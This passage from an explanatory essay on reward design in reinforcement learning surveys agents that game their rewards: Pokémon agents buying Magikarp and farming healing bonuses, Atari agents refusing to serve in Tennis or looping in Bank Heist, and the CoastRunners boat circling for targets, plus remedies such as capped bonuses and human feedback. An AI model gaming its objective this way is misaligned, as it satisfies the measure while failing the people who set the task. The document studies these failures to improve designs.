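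Whidden also rewarded the agent for the combined level of the Pokémon in its party, to encourage it to fight and catch more of them. One character in the game sells a nearly useless Pokémon called Magikarp, which adds five levels at once, and the agent bought it more than 10,000 times. When the agent put some Pokémon into storage at a healing centre, the party's total level fell and the agent lost a large amount of reward. It then avoided healing centres altogether until Whidden changed the reward again.

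The agent may also have found a way to stall without a pause button. A viewer of the video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) commented that the agent "refused to press the A button when it lost". Text boxes in the game stay open until the player presses a button, so any of them can serve as a pause.

*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) studied such bonuses more systematically. The agent could press A, B, Start and the four directions, but not Select. It earned 2 points for each event, such as beating a trainer, and 0.005 for each new map coordinate. It also earned a bonus whenever its Pokémon regained health. Restoring one Pokémon from almost no health to full health earned 2.5 points, more than beating a trainer.

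The agent received a bonus for gaining health but no penalty for losing it, the same flaw that made the bicycle agent ride in circles. Agents that started with the Pokémon Bulbasaur could collect the bonus almost endlessly by fighting wild Zubats in a cave on the way to the second gym. Zubats drain health from their opponents and Bulbasaur has a similar move, so the two kept taking health back from each other. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent went to a healing centre and collected the bonus there too. In some runs with other starting Pokémon, the agent stayed near the first town, fought wild Pokémon and had the player's mother heal the party.

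Pleines and colleagues then removed the healing bonus and trained the agents again. The table gives averages over five training runs, which often differed widely. Cerulean City has the second gym, and Misty is its leader.

| Agent | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Heals per episode | Healing-centre visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle, with healing bonus | 85% | 27% | 12.8 | 19.1 |
| Squirtle, without | 91% | 7% | 1.5 | 0.04 |
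| Bulbasaur, with healing bonus | 0% | 0% | 399.3 | 88.2 |
| Bulbasaur, without | 26% | 0% | 8.7 | 0.01 |

Removing the bonus stopped the endless battles, and about a quarter of the Bulbasaur episodes then reached the city. But the bonus had also led agents that did not exploit it to visit healing centres. Without it, agents almost never visited one, so when their party fainted they had to walk back from their starting town. The Squirtle agents also beat Misty less often.

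Performance was similarly sensitive to the exploration bonus. Without it, agents reached none of the milestones. When the bonus was ten times its normal size, agents beat the first gym leader in only 4% of episodes, because they explored almost constantly and avoided battles and menus to save steps.

Discounting also made the agents hurry. When they could choose their first Pokémon, they consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is much better against the first gym leader. Charmander was one step closer than Squirtle and two steps closer than Bulbasaur, and picking any of them gave an immediate reward. The gym battle came more than 3,000 steps later. At the discount factor used, γ = 0.997, a reward that far away counts for about 0.0001 of its original value. Discounting reduces the weight of later losses, but it also favors earlier rewards, even if the agent has to make a bad choice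 to get them.

A group that included David Rubinstein, a co-author of this study, announced in March 2025 that its own agent had finished the game. In the online discussion of the announcement, *Beating Pokemon Red with RL and <10M Parameters* (2025), someone apparently on the team explained why they had added rewards for reaching particular places. Without them, agents wandered the world collecting other rewards, or gathered in a tower to fight wild Pokémon, instead of entering a hideout that the story requires.

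### PokeRL's removed buttons and penalties

*PokeRL* covers only the opening of the game, divided into three tasks: leaving the player's house, reaching tall grass and winning the first battle against a rival. In early experiments the agent pressed A or Start over and over, did nothing, or paced between two tiles. Pacing raised its score because it earned 0.2 points for each tile it moved. With a discount factor of 0.999, earning 0.2 points per step forever is worth 200 points, four times the largest single reward in the game. A potential-based bonus would have removed this gain, but the designers kept the movement reward and penalised repetition instead.

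They removed Start and Select from the action set because these open menus and attract pointless presses. At one point the agent had learned to save the game when it reached the ground floor of the house. That left the four directions, A, B and the no-op, which presses nothing. The remaining guards act through the reward:

| What the agent does | When the guard applies | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
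| Returns to the same tile | After 3 visits in an episode, and again after 5 | A small penalty, then a larger one |
| Repeats a pattern, such as A, B, A, B | Checked over the last 20 actions | A penalty, with a small bonus for breaking the pattern |
| Keeps coming back near a recent position | Within a small radius | A penalty |
| Presses A or B repeatedly, or stays put | After 3 times in a row, and again after 5 | −0.1, then a further −0.2 |
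| Varies its actions | At least 4 different ones among the last several | A tiny bonus |

The designers first tried penalties roughly ten times larger than the final range of 0.02 to 0.2, and training collapsed. An untrained agent repeats itself constantly, so it collected penalties in almost every episode and its returns became strongly negative. The occasional reward for progress made little difference to the total. At ten times the final maximum, 25 penalties would cancel the 50 points for winning the rival battle. The smaller penalties still discouraged repetition but left the rewards for progress large enough to learn from.

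Two of the guards give bonuses that the agent could exploit. For example, it could collect the variety bonus by stepping up, right, down and left, which uses four different actions but returns the player to the starting tile. It would soon incur the penalties for revisiting tiles, so the guards partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

The penalties also apply to useful repetition. Pleines and colleagues found that even short dialogue took their agent at least ten steps to clear. If an agent presses A at all ten, the penalties in *PokeRL* add up to more than a point, as much as the agent earns for moving to a new tile. *PokeRL*'s designers mention that a person may have to trigger the dialogue by hand during testing. They don't say why, but the penalty for pressing A several times in a row may be part of the reason.

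### What the loop figures measure

The designers compared 1,000 episodes from before they added the guards against loops with 1,000 from after. The share of "loop episodes" fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. An episode counted as one if the agent visited one position more than ten times or the pattern detector fired more than 20 times.

The designers measured much the same signals that the guards penalise. The agent lost reward for visiting a tile more than three times, and the designers then counted how often it visited a tile more than ten times. The drop shows that the penalties changed the behaviour they targeted, which is useful to know because a harsher version had failed, but it is weak evidence that the agent played better. An agent could walk ten times around a large circuit, making no progress for hundreds of steps, and still avoid the label because it visited no tile more than ten times.

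The second comparison is of the agent's actions before and after the designers added guards against repeated presses. No-ops fell from 28.4% to 7.5% of actions, and movements rose from 27.2% to 68.2%. Presses of A alone made up 32.1% before the change, while A and B together made up 24.3% afterwards. The designers removed two buttons and added penalties between the two measurements, so it is unclear from these figures how much each change contributed. Movements also include presses towards a wall, which leave the player in place.

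*PokeRL* also reports that the entropy of the action distribution, a measure of how evenly the agent uses its buttons, rose from 1.21 bits before the guards to 1.82 bits after. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the shares of each button, which imply an entropy of at least 1.9 bits before the guards. The designers may have averaged the entropy over periods in which the agent favoured different buttons, which would give a lower figure.

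Success at the tasks would be better evidence of how much the guards contributed, but the designers give no success rates for an agent trained without them. The agent trained with the guards left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the grass in about 60% and won about half its battles against the rival.

In the most informative experiment, the designers gave one agent a map of the tiles it had already visited and trained another without the map, under the same rewards. The agent with the map visited an average of 48.1 different positions per episode, compared with 34.2 for the other, and took fewer steps for each new position. This may be partly because a penalty for revisiting tiles is hard to learn from if the agent can't see where it has been. The Snake agent had the same difficulty with a starvation timer that it couldn't observe.

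Pleines and colleagues measured progress by story milestones, which agents cannot reach by repetition alone. The Bulbasaur agents, for example, healed about 400 times per episode and collected a bonus each time, but never reached Cerulean City. Total reward is a less reliable measure of progress in a game with so many exploitable bonuses, though researchers still use it. *From Offline Trajectories to Online Adaptation* (Campese and Moschitti, 2026), a study of ways to prepare agents for *Pokémon Red*, reports a two- to eightfold advantage in cumulative reward for its method.

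### When later play needs the menu

If a designer removes a button instead of penalising it, the agent does not have to learn to avoid it, the designer does not have to tune a penalty, and the discount factor makes no difference. Removing Start in *Tetris* would also have had little downside. Murphy's program needed the button to get through the opening menus, but a designer could have begun each episode after the menus, with the button removed.

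Removing actions also leaves other ways to stall. *PokeRL* kept the no-op, and its agent still used it for 7.5% of actions. Removing the no-op as well would not have forced the agent to act usefully. Pleines and colleagues left the no-op out, but their agent still took about 25,000 steps to reach Cerulean City, more than twice as many as skilled human players. It also didn't seem to avoid wasting steps. Pressing B to cancel a Pokémon's evolution saves time, but the agent did so only at random.

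In *Pokémon Red*, removing the Start button causes a problem later in the game. *PokeRL* describes the menu buttons as useless or harmful for learning, which is fair for an agent that only has to leave a house, find some grass and win one battle. But to reach the third gym, the player must cut down a tree. This requires finding an item, using it to teach a Pokémon the move Cut, and then opening the Start menu in front of the tree to use the move. An agent without Start cannot get past the tree, even if it does everything else correctly.

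Keeping the Start button does not solve the problem by itself. The agents that Pleines and colleagues trained could press it, but none reached the third gym. Nothing earlier in the game had required the sequence of menu choices for Cut, so the agents had no reason to learn it. Pleines and colleagues think they would need to add a reward for those steps, but warn that further rewards could bring new exploits.

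Rubinstein's group initially took a third approach and let the environment operate the menus. *The Environment*, part of the group's documentation, lists scripts that teach the agent's Pokémon the moves Surf and Strength, use Surf on water, solve the puzzles that need Strength, and throw away ordinary items when the bag is full. The group also had scripts for teaching and using Cut, but later removed them and left those steps to the agent.

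With a script like this, the agent no longer has to open the menu, so a designer can block the menu without blocking progress in the game. However, the finished run demonstrates less, because an agent that crosses water after the environment taught and used Surf has learned where to go but not how to use the menu. In *Results and Concluding Thoughts*, the group reports winning runs with each remaining script turned off individually, but no stable run yet with all of them off at once.

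A designer could also enable the Start button only where the player needs it, such as in front of a tree that Cut can remove. That would prevent pausing elsewhere, but it would also reveal where to use the menu, which is part of what the agent was supposed to learn. Penalizing time spent in the menu reveals less, but the penalty has to be small enough that the agent still opens the menu when it needs to. With Cut, the agent would be penalized many times before it first saw a tree fall.

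## Time limits in Atari games, 2013–2021

Designers cannot remove a button that a game needs for ordinary play. In *Tennis* for the Atari 2600, a player who never serves never loses a point, but no point can be played without a serve. Researchers instead limited how long a game could last. The limit stopped experiments from running forever, but agents still learned not to serve. It also changed the scores of agents that did play, and by 2021 researchers disagreed about whether to keep it.

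### Five minutes or thirty

In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012, published in a journal in 2013), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues presented software that lets an agent play dozens of Atari games through one interface. They wanted to test whether a single learning method could handle many games without custom rules for each. The software reports the score and the end of the game, and it can also end an episode after a set number of frames. A footnote explains that a few games need this limit, such as *Tennis*, where an agent can stall the game by refusing to serve.

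"The Arcade Learning Environment" (2013) reported experiments in which every episode ended after five minutes, or 18,000 frames. Learning agents beat simple baselines in 40 of 55 games. But in *Tennis*, the basketball game *Double Dunk* and *Journey Escape*, the best score came from a baseline that did nothing. An agent needs fairly elaborate play to win its first point in *Tennis*, but it can avoid losing points by standing idle. The time limit did not affect this, because an idle agent scores 0 however long the episode lasts.

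Most later researchers used a limit of 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames, though Machado, Bellemare and colleagues kept five minutes in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). Thirty minutes is still the default in EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of a game at once.

The time limit matters most in games that a good agent never loses. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, point out that scores in *Atlantis* and *Enduro* grow roughly in proportion to playing time, so a 30-minute score is about six times a five-minute one. Several leading agents have almost identical scores in *Atlantis* because they all survive until the cut-off. The highest published *Atlantis* score, 2,311,815, seems impossible to reach in 30 minutes, so whoever measured it probably let the game run longer by mistake.

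### Ending the episode at a lost life

Many Atari games give the player several lives, and researchers also disagreed about which loss should end an episode. Bellemare and colleagues ended the episode only when the game was over. DQN is an agent that replaces the Snake exercise's table with a neural network that reads the screen. Its developers ended each training episode at the first lost life but tested the agent on whole games. Machado and colleagues explain that an agent trained on whole games often has difficulty learning what a lost life means.

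Losing a life lowers the agent's expected future reward more if it ends the episode. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so its future is worth about 100. If losing a life ends the episode, the agent counts all later reward as zero and loses about 100. If the game instead resumes after a pause of 20 steps, the future is still worth 0.99²⁰ × 100, or about 82, so the agent loses only about 18. The end of the game may be thousands of steps away, so discounting leaves it with almost no effect on this estimate.

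Machado and colleagues recommend ending an episode only when the game is over, not each time the agent loses a life. They argue that a general agent should not need game-specific information such as the number of lives left, and they cite a finding that ending episodes when a life is lost can make agents play worse. This may be because an agent that overvalues each life avoids risks worth taking.

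The two conventions also produce different scores. *TorchBeast* (2019), which describes a training platform of the same name, reports reward per life, so its scores are lower than whole-game scores by a factor of roughly the number of lives in each game. A reader who compared the two directly would greatly underestimate the agents.

When play continues after a lost life, an agent can also stall by not restarting the game. In *Breakout* and many other games, the player has to press a particular button, usually Fire, to start, and some games require it again after each lost life. Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents could stand idle for a long time because they did not press it, filling their memory of past play with useless steps. The agents had all 18 joystick actions to choose from, as Machado and colleagues recommend, which probably made the right one harder to find. EnvPool has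 an option to start the game automatically, but Toromanoff and colleagues think a general agent should learn to do it.

### Sticky actions against memorised games

The Atari 2600 has no source of randomness, so the same inputs from the start always produce the same game. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called the Brute, which stores the sequences it has tried in a tree. It usually repeats the best sequence so far, but occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

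Sticky actions are meant to stop agents from relying on memorised sequences of moves. On each frame, the environment has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's choice. An agent that watches the screen can correct for a delay of a frame or two, but one that replays a memorised sequence can't. If a sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

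Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN on five games, with and without sticky actions. The last column gives the scores that Toromanoff and colleagues list for a player that presses buttons at random.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 269 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 414 |
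| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 0.0 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 88 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 136 |

Sticky actions reduced the Brute to about the level of random play in every game. DQN lost at most 11% of its score. An older learning method in the same experiment lost up to 19%, so sticky actions can somewhat lower the scores even of agents that respond to the screen.

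Other researchers had tried to prevent memorisation by starting each game with a random number of no-ops or from a position in a person's game. Everything after the start remained predictable, so programs like the Brute still did well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones disrupts memorised sequences, but it penalises careful players more than sticky actions do. In *Q\*bert*, one random move can send the character off the edge of the pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent near the edge can switch to the no-op early, and the dangerous move will probably have stopped repeating before it can carry the character off.

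According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the documentation for the current Atari software, 0.25 was the highest probability of sticky actions at which human testers did not notice lag. Sticky actions are on by default, but the Farama Foundation lists their probability as 0.25 in versions v0 and v5 of the games and zero in v4, so an agent trained on v4 could still memorise. Sticky actions don't always prevent memorisation, either. In the Sonic benchmark, which has a similar delay, a program that replayed its best button sequences still did better than PPO.

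### Tennis, BattleZone and the stuck timer

Machado and colleagues made no recommendation about episode length. Toromanoff and colleagues proposed removing the limit, partly because it had failed at its original purpose. In *Tennis* and the jungle game *Pitfall*, an agent that explores at random loses far more points than it gains, so it learns to do nothing. Toromanoff and colleagues argue that this happens with or without a limit, while the limit distorts the results of every other game.

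The usual way of scoring Atari agents even rewarded them for refusing to play. Researchers commonly put scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a human beginner is 100%. In *Tennis*, random play scores −23.92 and the beginner −8.3, so an agent that never serves and scores 0 reaches

(0 + 23.92) / (−8.3 + 23.92) = 153%

In *Double Dunk*, the human beginner scored −16.4 and random play scored −18.14. An idle agent would get a human-normalized score of more than 1,000%, and someone who read only the percentages would think it was a superhuman player.

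Having no time limit caused a different problem. In the tank game *BattleZone*, an emulator bug consistently put the game into a state it could not leave. Taking random actions for more than 20 hours neither earned a reward nor ended the episode. The same thing happened less often in *Yars' Revenge*. A single such episode can ruin a training run, because the agent collects only useless experience from then on.

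Toromanoff and colleagues therefore recommended a stuck timer, which ends a game after five minutes without any reward. An agent that keeps scoring can play indefinitely, although in practice they stopped games at 100 hours. The timer ends frozen games of *BattleZone* and idle games of *Tennis* without shortening a good game of *Atlantis*. It does not give the idle *Tennis* agent a reason to serve, since the agent still scores 0. It could also cut off an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze game in which random play earns nothing, while the agent was still heading towards its first reward.

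They tested two agents under these rules: Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, and their own variant, Rainbow-IQN. They compared the agents' scores with human world records instead of a beginner's scores, so 0% is the score from random play and 100% is the world record. The table covers 58 games.

| Agent | Limit on the test game | Median | Mean | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
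| Rainbow | 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| Rainbow | 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| Rainbow | None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN | 5 minutes | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
| Rainbow-IQN | 30 minutes | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| Rainbow-IQN | None | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

Rainbow with a 30-minute limit has the same median score as Rainbow-IQN with a five-minute limit, so a researcher comparing papers that used different limits could miss the entire improvement between the two agents. The median changes only a little with a longer limit, probably because the agent dies early in a typical game. The mean changes more because of a few games that the agent can play indefinitely. Rainbow-IQN was still scoring after 100 hours in *Atlantis*, *Defender* and *Asteroids*. Toromanoff and colleagues counted each of these as 200% of the record, so the three games account for about 10 percentage points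 of the 30.89% mean.

The table shows the effect of changing the length of the test, but not of training under different limits, because all of an agent's rows come from the same training. It also doesn't cover refusing to serve, because Toromanoff and colleagues left out *Tennis* and *Double Dunk*, which have no registered world record, from these averages.

Other rules affected the results at least as much as the time limit. Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.20%. When Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow with sticky actions, whole-game episodes and all 18 actions, the median at 30 minutes was 2.61%. They changed all three rules at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

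### A loop that resets the clock

Toromanoff and colleagues describe a loop in *Bank Heist* that their own timer cannot stop. A bonus reappears whenever the player changes level, and the agent learned to collect it over and over until time ran out, without ever reaching a good score. They saw very similar loops in *Elevator Action*, *Kangaroo*, *Krull* and *Tutankham*.

Each bonus resets the stuck timer. To fill 100 hours, an agent needs only one reward every five minutes, or about 1,200 in total, and the *Bank Heist* agent collected them continuously. Because the timer detects only an absence of reward, it stops idling and frozen games but not score loops. Requiring another kind of progress, such as a change of level, would not stop this loop, because changing levels made the bonus reappear. A designer would have to count only levels the agent had not visited before, and would need a separate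 definition of progress for each game.

To put all games on a similar scale, Toromanoff and colleagues clipped every reward during training to between −1 and 1, so a large reward counted for no more than a small one. In *Bowling*, this led agents to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. Clipping may also have encouraged the loops, because an agent has less reason to complete a level if the bonus counts for no more than an item it can collect repeatedly.

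Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, rejects unlimited episodes because an agent circling in *Kangaroo* would never stop. Fan recommends a cap of 30 minutes instead. A cap also requires an agent to reach a high score quickly, which Fan considers part of playing well.

The length of a typical training run supports Fan's argument. Researchers typically train an Atari agent on 200 million frames. One looping episode of 100 hours uses 21.6 million frames, so ten would exceed that total. With a cap of 30 minutes, the same number of frames allows at least 1,850 episodes, and each one gives the agent another chance to find something better than the loop.

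However, Fan also compares agents with human world records, which Toromanoff and colleagues note took several hours of play to set. Under Fan's rules, an agent has to match them in half an hour. That is possible in some games, but Fan counts at least 35 of 57 records that no agent had broken, and the cap may be the obstacle for some of these. One compromise would be to keep the cap during training, where loops waste frames, and remove it for the final test, but Fan and Toromanoff's group both reject using different rules for training and testing.

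Scores would not all be comparable even if researchers agreed on a time limit. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) reports that five versions of DQN with the same settings learned at different rates on three Atari games. One difference was that one library filled in missing frames with copies of a frame, while another used zeros.

### The learning error at the cut-off

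A time limit can also affect what the agent learns. Suppose again that an agent earns 1 point per step with γ = 0.99 and could go on forever, so its future is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If a time limit cuts off the game and the learning program treats this as a termination, the estimate with k steps left becomes

(1 − 0.99ᵏ) / (1 − 0.99)

| Steps before the cut-off | Estimated value | True value |
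|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 100 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 100 |

Ten steps before the cut-off, the agent estimates its future reward at less than a tenth of the true value. It might then take a reward of 20 that ends the game, even though playing on would be worth 100.

Pardo and colleagues propose adding back the value of the state at the cut-off, discounted by the number of steps until then. In the example, the ten remaining rewards are worth 9.6 and the state at the cut-off is worth 100, so the total is again 9.6 + 0.99¹⁰ × 100 = 100. In practice, the agent uses its own estimate of that state's value, which researchers call bootstrapping. The correction works only as well as the estimate, so the agent needs enough experience of what happens beyond the states where episodes usually stop.

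An Atari agent usually cannot see how much time is left, so it cannot learn a separate value for each row of the table. The same position sometimes occurs near the cut-off and sometimes long before it, and the agent learns a blend. If one position recurs throughout an episode of T steps, one update in T treats the future as worthless. The estimate then settles at

V = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − 1/T))

With a limit of 200 steps, this gives about 67 instead of 100. But Atari agents usually choose an action every four frames, so a five-minute limit is 4,500 steps and a 30-minute limit is 27,000, which give estimates of 97.8 and 99.6. This fits a remark by Pardo and colleagues that ignoring the remaining time does little harm in Atari games because agents rarely reach the limit.

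The calculation also bears on Fan's argument, because a 30-minute cap lowers the estimated value of a steady loop by less than half a percent, even if the learning program treats the cut-off as a termination. Although the cap limits how many frames an agent wastes by circling in *Kangaroo*, it gives the agent almost no reason to stop.

In tasks with short limits, the error can change the agent's behaviour. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move cost 1, standing still cost nothing, and every episode stopped after three steps. They trained three agents:

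- The first treated the cut-off as a termination and could not see the time. It always headed for the nearer goal, even when it could not arrive in time.
- The second could see the time. It went to the nearer goal if three steps were enough and otherwise stood still.
- The third treated the cut-off as a truncation. It always headed for the goal worth 50.

The first agent is wrong whatever the purpose of the limit, but whether the second or the third is right depends on that purpose. If the task really lasts three steps, the designer should show the agent the time remaining and terminate the episode at the end. If the limit is only there to restart the game, the designer should truncate the episode and let the agent count the rewards it expects after the cutoff.

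Mishandled limits also interfere with learning from stored experience, which DQN and Rainbow rely on. As an agent improves, it reaches the time limit in different places, so old records of where episodes ended become misleading. In another grid task, with a limit of 200 steps, learning became much worse as Pardo and colleagues enlarged the memory that stored this experience. When they bootstrapped at the cut-off, the memory's size made almost no difference.

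### Two signals instead of one

For years, Gym, the most widely used software, made this mistake easy. It returned the same signal, "done", however an episode ended. A separate field recorded whether a time limit had ended it, but many programmers did not know about the field. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the first four tutorials that Google returned for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled time limits correctly.

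Gym 0.26 and Gymnasium return two signals, "terminated" and "truncated". The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* shows the one-word change that this requires in the learning code. Each signal equals 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't:

- before: target = reward + γ × (1 − done) × value of the next state
- after: target = reward + γ × (1 − terminated) × value of the next state

At a truncation, "done" is 1 and removes the future from the first formula, while "terminated" is 0 and leaves it in the second.

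The developers considered putting the extra information inside the old signal so that existing programs would still run. They rejected this because those programs would have kept the error, and their owners would have had no prompt to fix it. Programs written for the old version therefore have to change to accept the additional signal, though their owners can still use it incorrectly. The Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive*, a later article on running several environments at once, still mentions the option of not bootstrapping at a truncation and accepting the error.

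### Short limits and early resets

Even a correctly handled time limit can make an agent look better than it is in a comparison. In *Mountain Car*, a standard test problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. The agent receives −1 per step, so a slow agent scores badly. The original versions had no such limit, and an agent could take a few thousand steps to finish its first episode. Gym later introduced a limit of 200 steps, so no agent could score worse than −200.

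Suppose agents receive a reward of −1 for each step until they escape. One agent always escapes in 150 steps. Another escapes in 100 steps in 60% of episodes and never escapes in the rest. With a limit of 200 steps, the second agent averages −140 and looks better than the first, which averages −150. With a limit of 10,000 steps, the second agent averages −4,060.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, shows the effect of time limits on a real learning algorithm by comparing limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. Shorter limits made the average look better and hid much of the variation between runs. They can also help the agent learn, because a cut-off returns a stuck car to the start. The guide recommends a limit long enough that agents rarely reach it, but shorter than the whole experiment. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay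 per step* (2023), a study of DQN in *Mountain Car*, follows this advice and raises the limit from 200 steps to 2,000.

An agent that can restart at will has an advantage if restarting helps when it is stuck. The Atari console has a reset switch, but according to the current software's documentation, most interfaces ignore it, and the software stops the game at the end of an episode until it receives a separate command. In the Sonic benchmark, Nichol and colleagues forbid agents to use software commands to start a new episode early. They don't explain the rule, but each agent has only a million timesteps on a test level. An agent that got stuck in every episode and waited for the 4,500-timestep limit would have about 222 attempts, while one that could restart at will would have many more. An agent can still restart by getting Sonic killed, since losing a life also ends the episode, and the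 reward includes no separate penalty for dying.

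## Endless scoring and corner cutting since 2016

A time limit can stop a score loop from using up a whole training run, but it gives the agent little reason to leave the loop. A designer has to change the reward to give it a stronger reason. A motorboat that circled for points became the best-known example of a score loop in 2016. Designers have since tried limiting how often an agent can collect a bonus, learning the reward from people's judgements, and adding a separate penalty for each shortcut.

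### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so they used the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

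The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit each one just as it reappeared. While doing this, it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Its average score was 20% higher than human players' scores, and higher than anyone could reach by completing the course normally. It would have looked superhuman to someone who saw only the score, as would the *Tennis* agent that reached 153% by never serving.

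Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as reward shaping that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. The game's score contained no reward for finishing, so a potential-based bonus would have had nothing to guide the agent towards.

Clark and Amodei proposed three remedies but didn't test any of them on the boat. The agent could imitate recordings of people playing, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could also rate the agent's episodes or share the controls, and Clark and Amodei suggested that very little feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could train on many similar games and learn that the goal of a race is usually to finish. They noted that this last approach could fail, because an agent that has played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly assume that leaving the road never matters much. If a neural network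 infers the reward from those games, it could also give high values to situations that match no sensible goal.

### When a loop beats a prize

Suppose a boat is 200 steps from the finish, where it would receive 50 points and the episode would end. It could instead circle in a lagoon and hit a target every 10 steps, for 1 point each. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the returns are:

- finish: 0.99²⁰⁰ × 50 ≈ 6.7
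- circle forever: 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + … = 0.99¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 9.5

Circling is better than finishing, although the prize for finishing is worth as much as 50 targets. The prize would be worth more than circling if the boat were within 165 steps of the finish. An agent that starts near the end of the course may therefore race properly, even though the same agent never finishes when it starts further back.

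Changing the discount factor does not help in this example. A lower γ shrinks the value of the distant prize more than that of the next target, and a higher γ adds more to the value of the loop because the loop yields points indefinitely. The prize needed to outweigh the loop is smallest at a γ of about 0.995, where it must be worth more than 53 points. At γ = 0.99 it must be worth about 71. A designer could raise the prize that far, but only after finding the loop and working out how fast it yields points.

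Limiting the bonus works even if the designer has not found the loop. Suppose the boat can circle the lagoon in 30 steps, hitting three targets each lap. The designer could let each target give points only once, or cap the total from targets at 9 points, which is three laps' worth.

| Rule for targets | Circle forever | Go straight to the finish | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every time | 9.5 | 6.7 | Circle forever |
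| Pay up to 9 points in total | 5.6 | 6.7 | Three laps, then finish: 8.3 |
| Pay once each | 2.5 | 6.7 | One lap, then finish: 7.4 |

With either limit, the boat finishes the race, but it doesn't go straight to the finish. As long as the targets give points, it scores more by taking another lap than by leaving, so it takes every lap the cap allows.

The agent also needs to observe which targets are used up. Otherwise the lagoon looks the same after the last reward as before it, and the agent has the same problem as the snake that could not see its starvation timer. The limit must last for the whole episode, unlike in *Bank Heist*, where the bonus came back with every change of level.

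### Learning the reward from people

Amodei and others tried out the idea of human feedback on Atari games and simulated robots the following year. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents that never saw the game's score. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network called a reward model then learned to assign a reward to each step, so that the preferred clips had higher totals. If two clips have totals A and B, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

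e^A / (e^A + e^B)

The agent trained on the model's rewards, and clips of its latest play went back to the person to compare. If the model scored one clip 1 point higher than another, the person should prefer it about 73% of the time. The experiments with real people as judges each took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

When Christiano and colleagues collected no new human judgements during training, the *Pong* agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played extremely long rallies. The reward model had probably been trained on many early clips of the agent missing the ball and few of it scoring. A person giving new feedback would have seen the long rallies and could have preferred clips in which the agent scored.

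Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined two of the remedies from the boat post, human feedback and recordings of human play, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They still reported some problems with reward hacking. Their agents beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and clearly outplayed humans in two.

The combination also helped in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where agents trained on judgements without recordings made no progress because random play gave the judges nothing useful to compare. But in *Private Eye*, agents trained with both did much worse than agents trained by imitation alone, unless the researchers also used the recordings as examples of preferred play.

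These experiments provide limited evidence about the boat. In most of them, the judge was a program that selected whichever clip earned more of the game's own score, so it would have selected the circling boat. The human judges were contractors told to consider only the outcome visible in a clip. Clips lasted about 1.7 seconds in the study by Ibarz and colleagues, and in so short a clip, a boat hitting a target in the lagoon looks much like one hitting a target on the route.

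Clark and Amodei had suggested judging whole episodes, in which the failure to finish would be obvious, but people can judge far fewer whole episodes than short clips. Christiano and colleagues used clips and gathered about 100 times as many comparisons as earlier work that used whole runs, for less than 10 times the human time. Judges also have to be able to see what is wrong. The simulated claw that only appeared to grasp its object came from the same project, and more judgements from the same camera angle would not have exposed the failure.

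### Camping in NetHack

*NetHack*, a dungeon game from 1987, has a clear goal, but agents almost never reach it. The player must descend through around 50 levels, take an amulet, return to the surface and ascend to become a demigod. Death is permanent, and a winning game takes hundreds of thousands of steps. An agent rewarded only for ascending would learn nothing, so researchers usually train agents to increase the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper.

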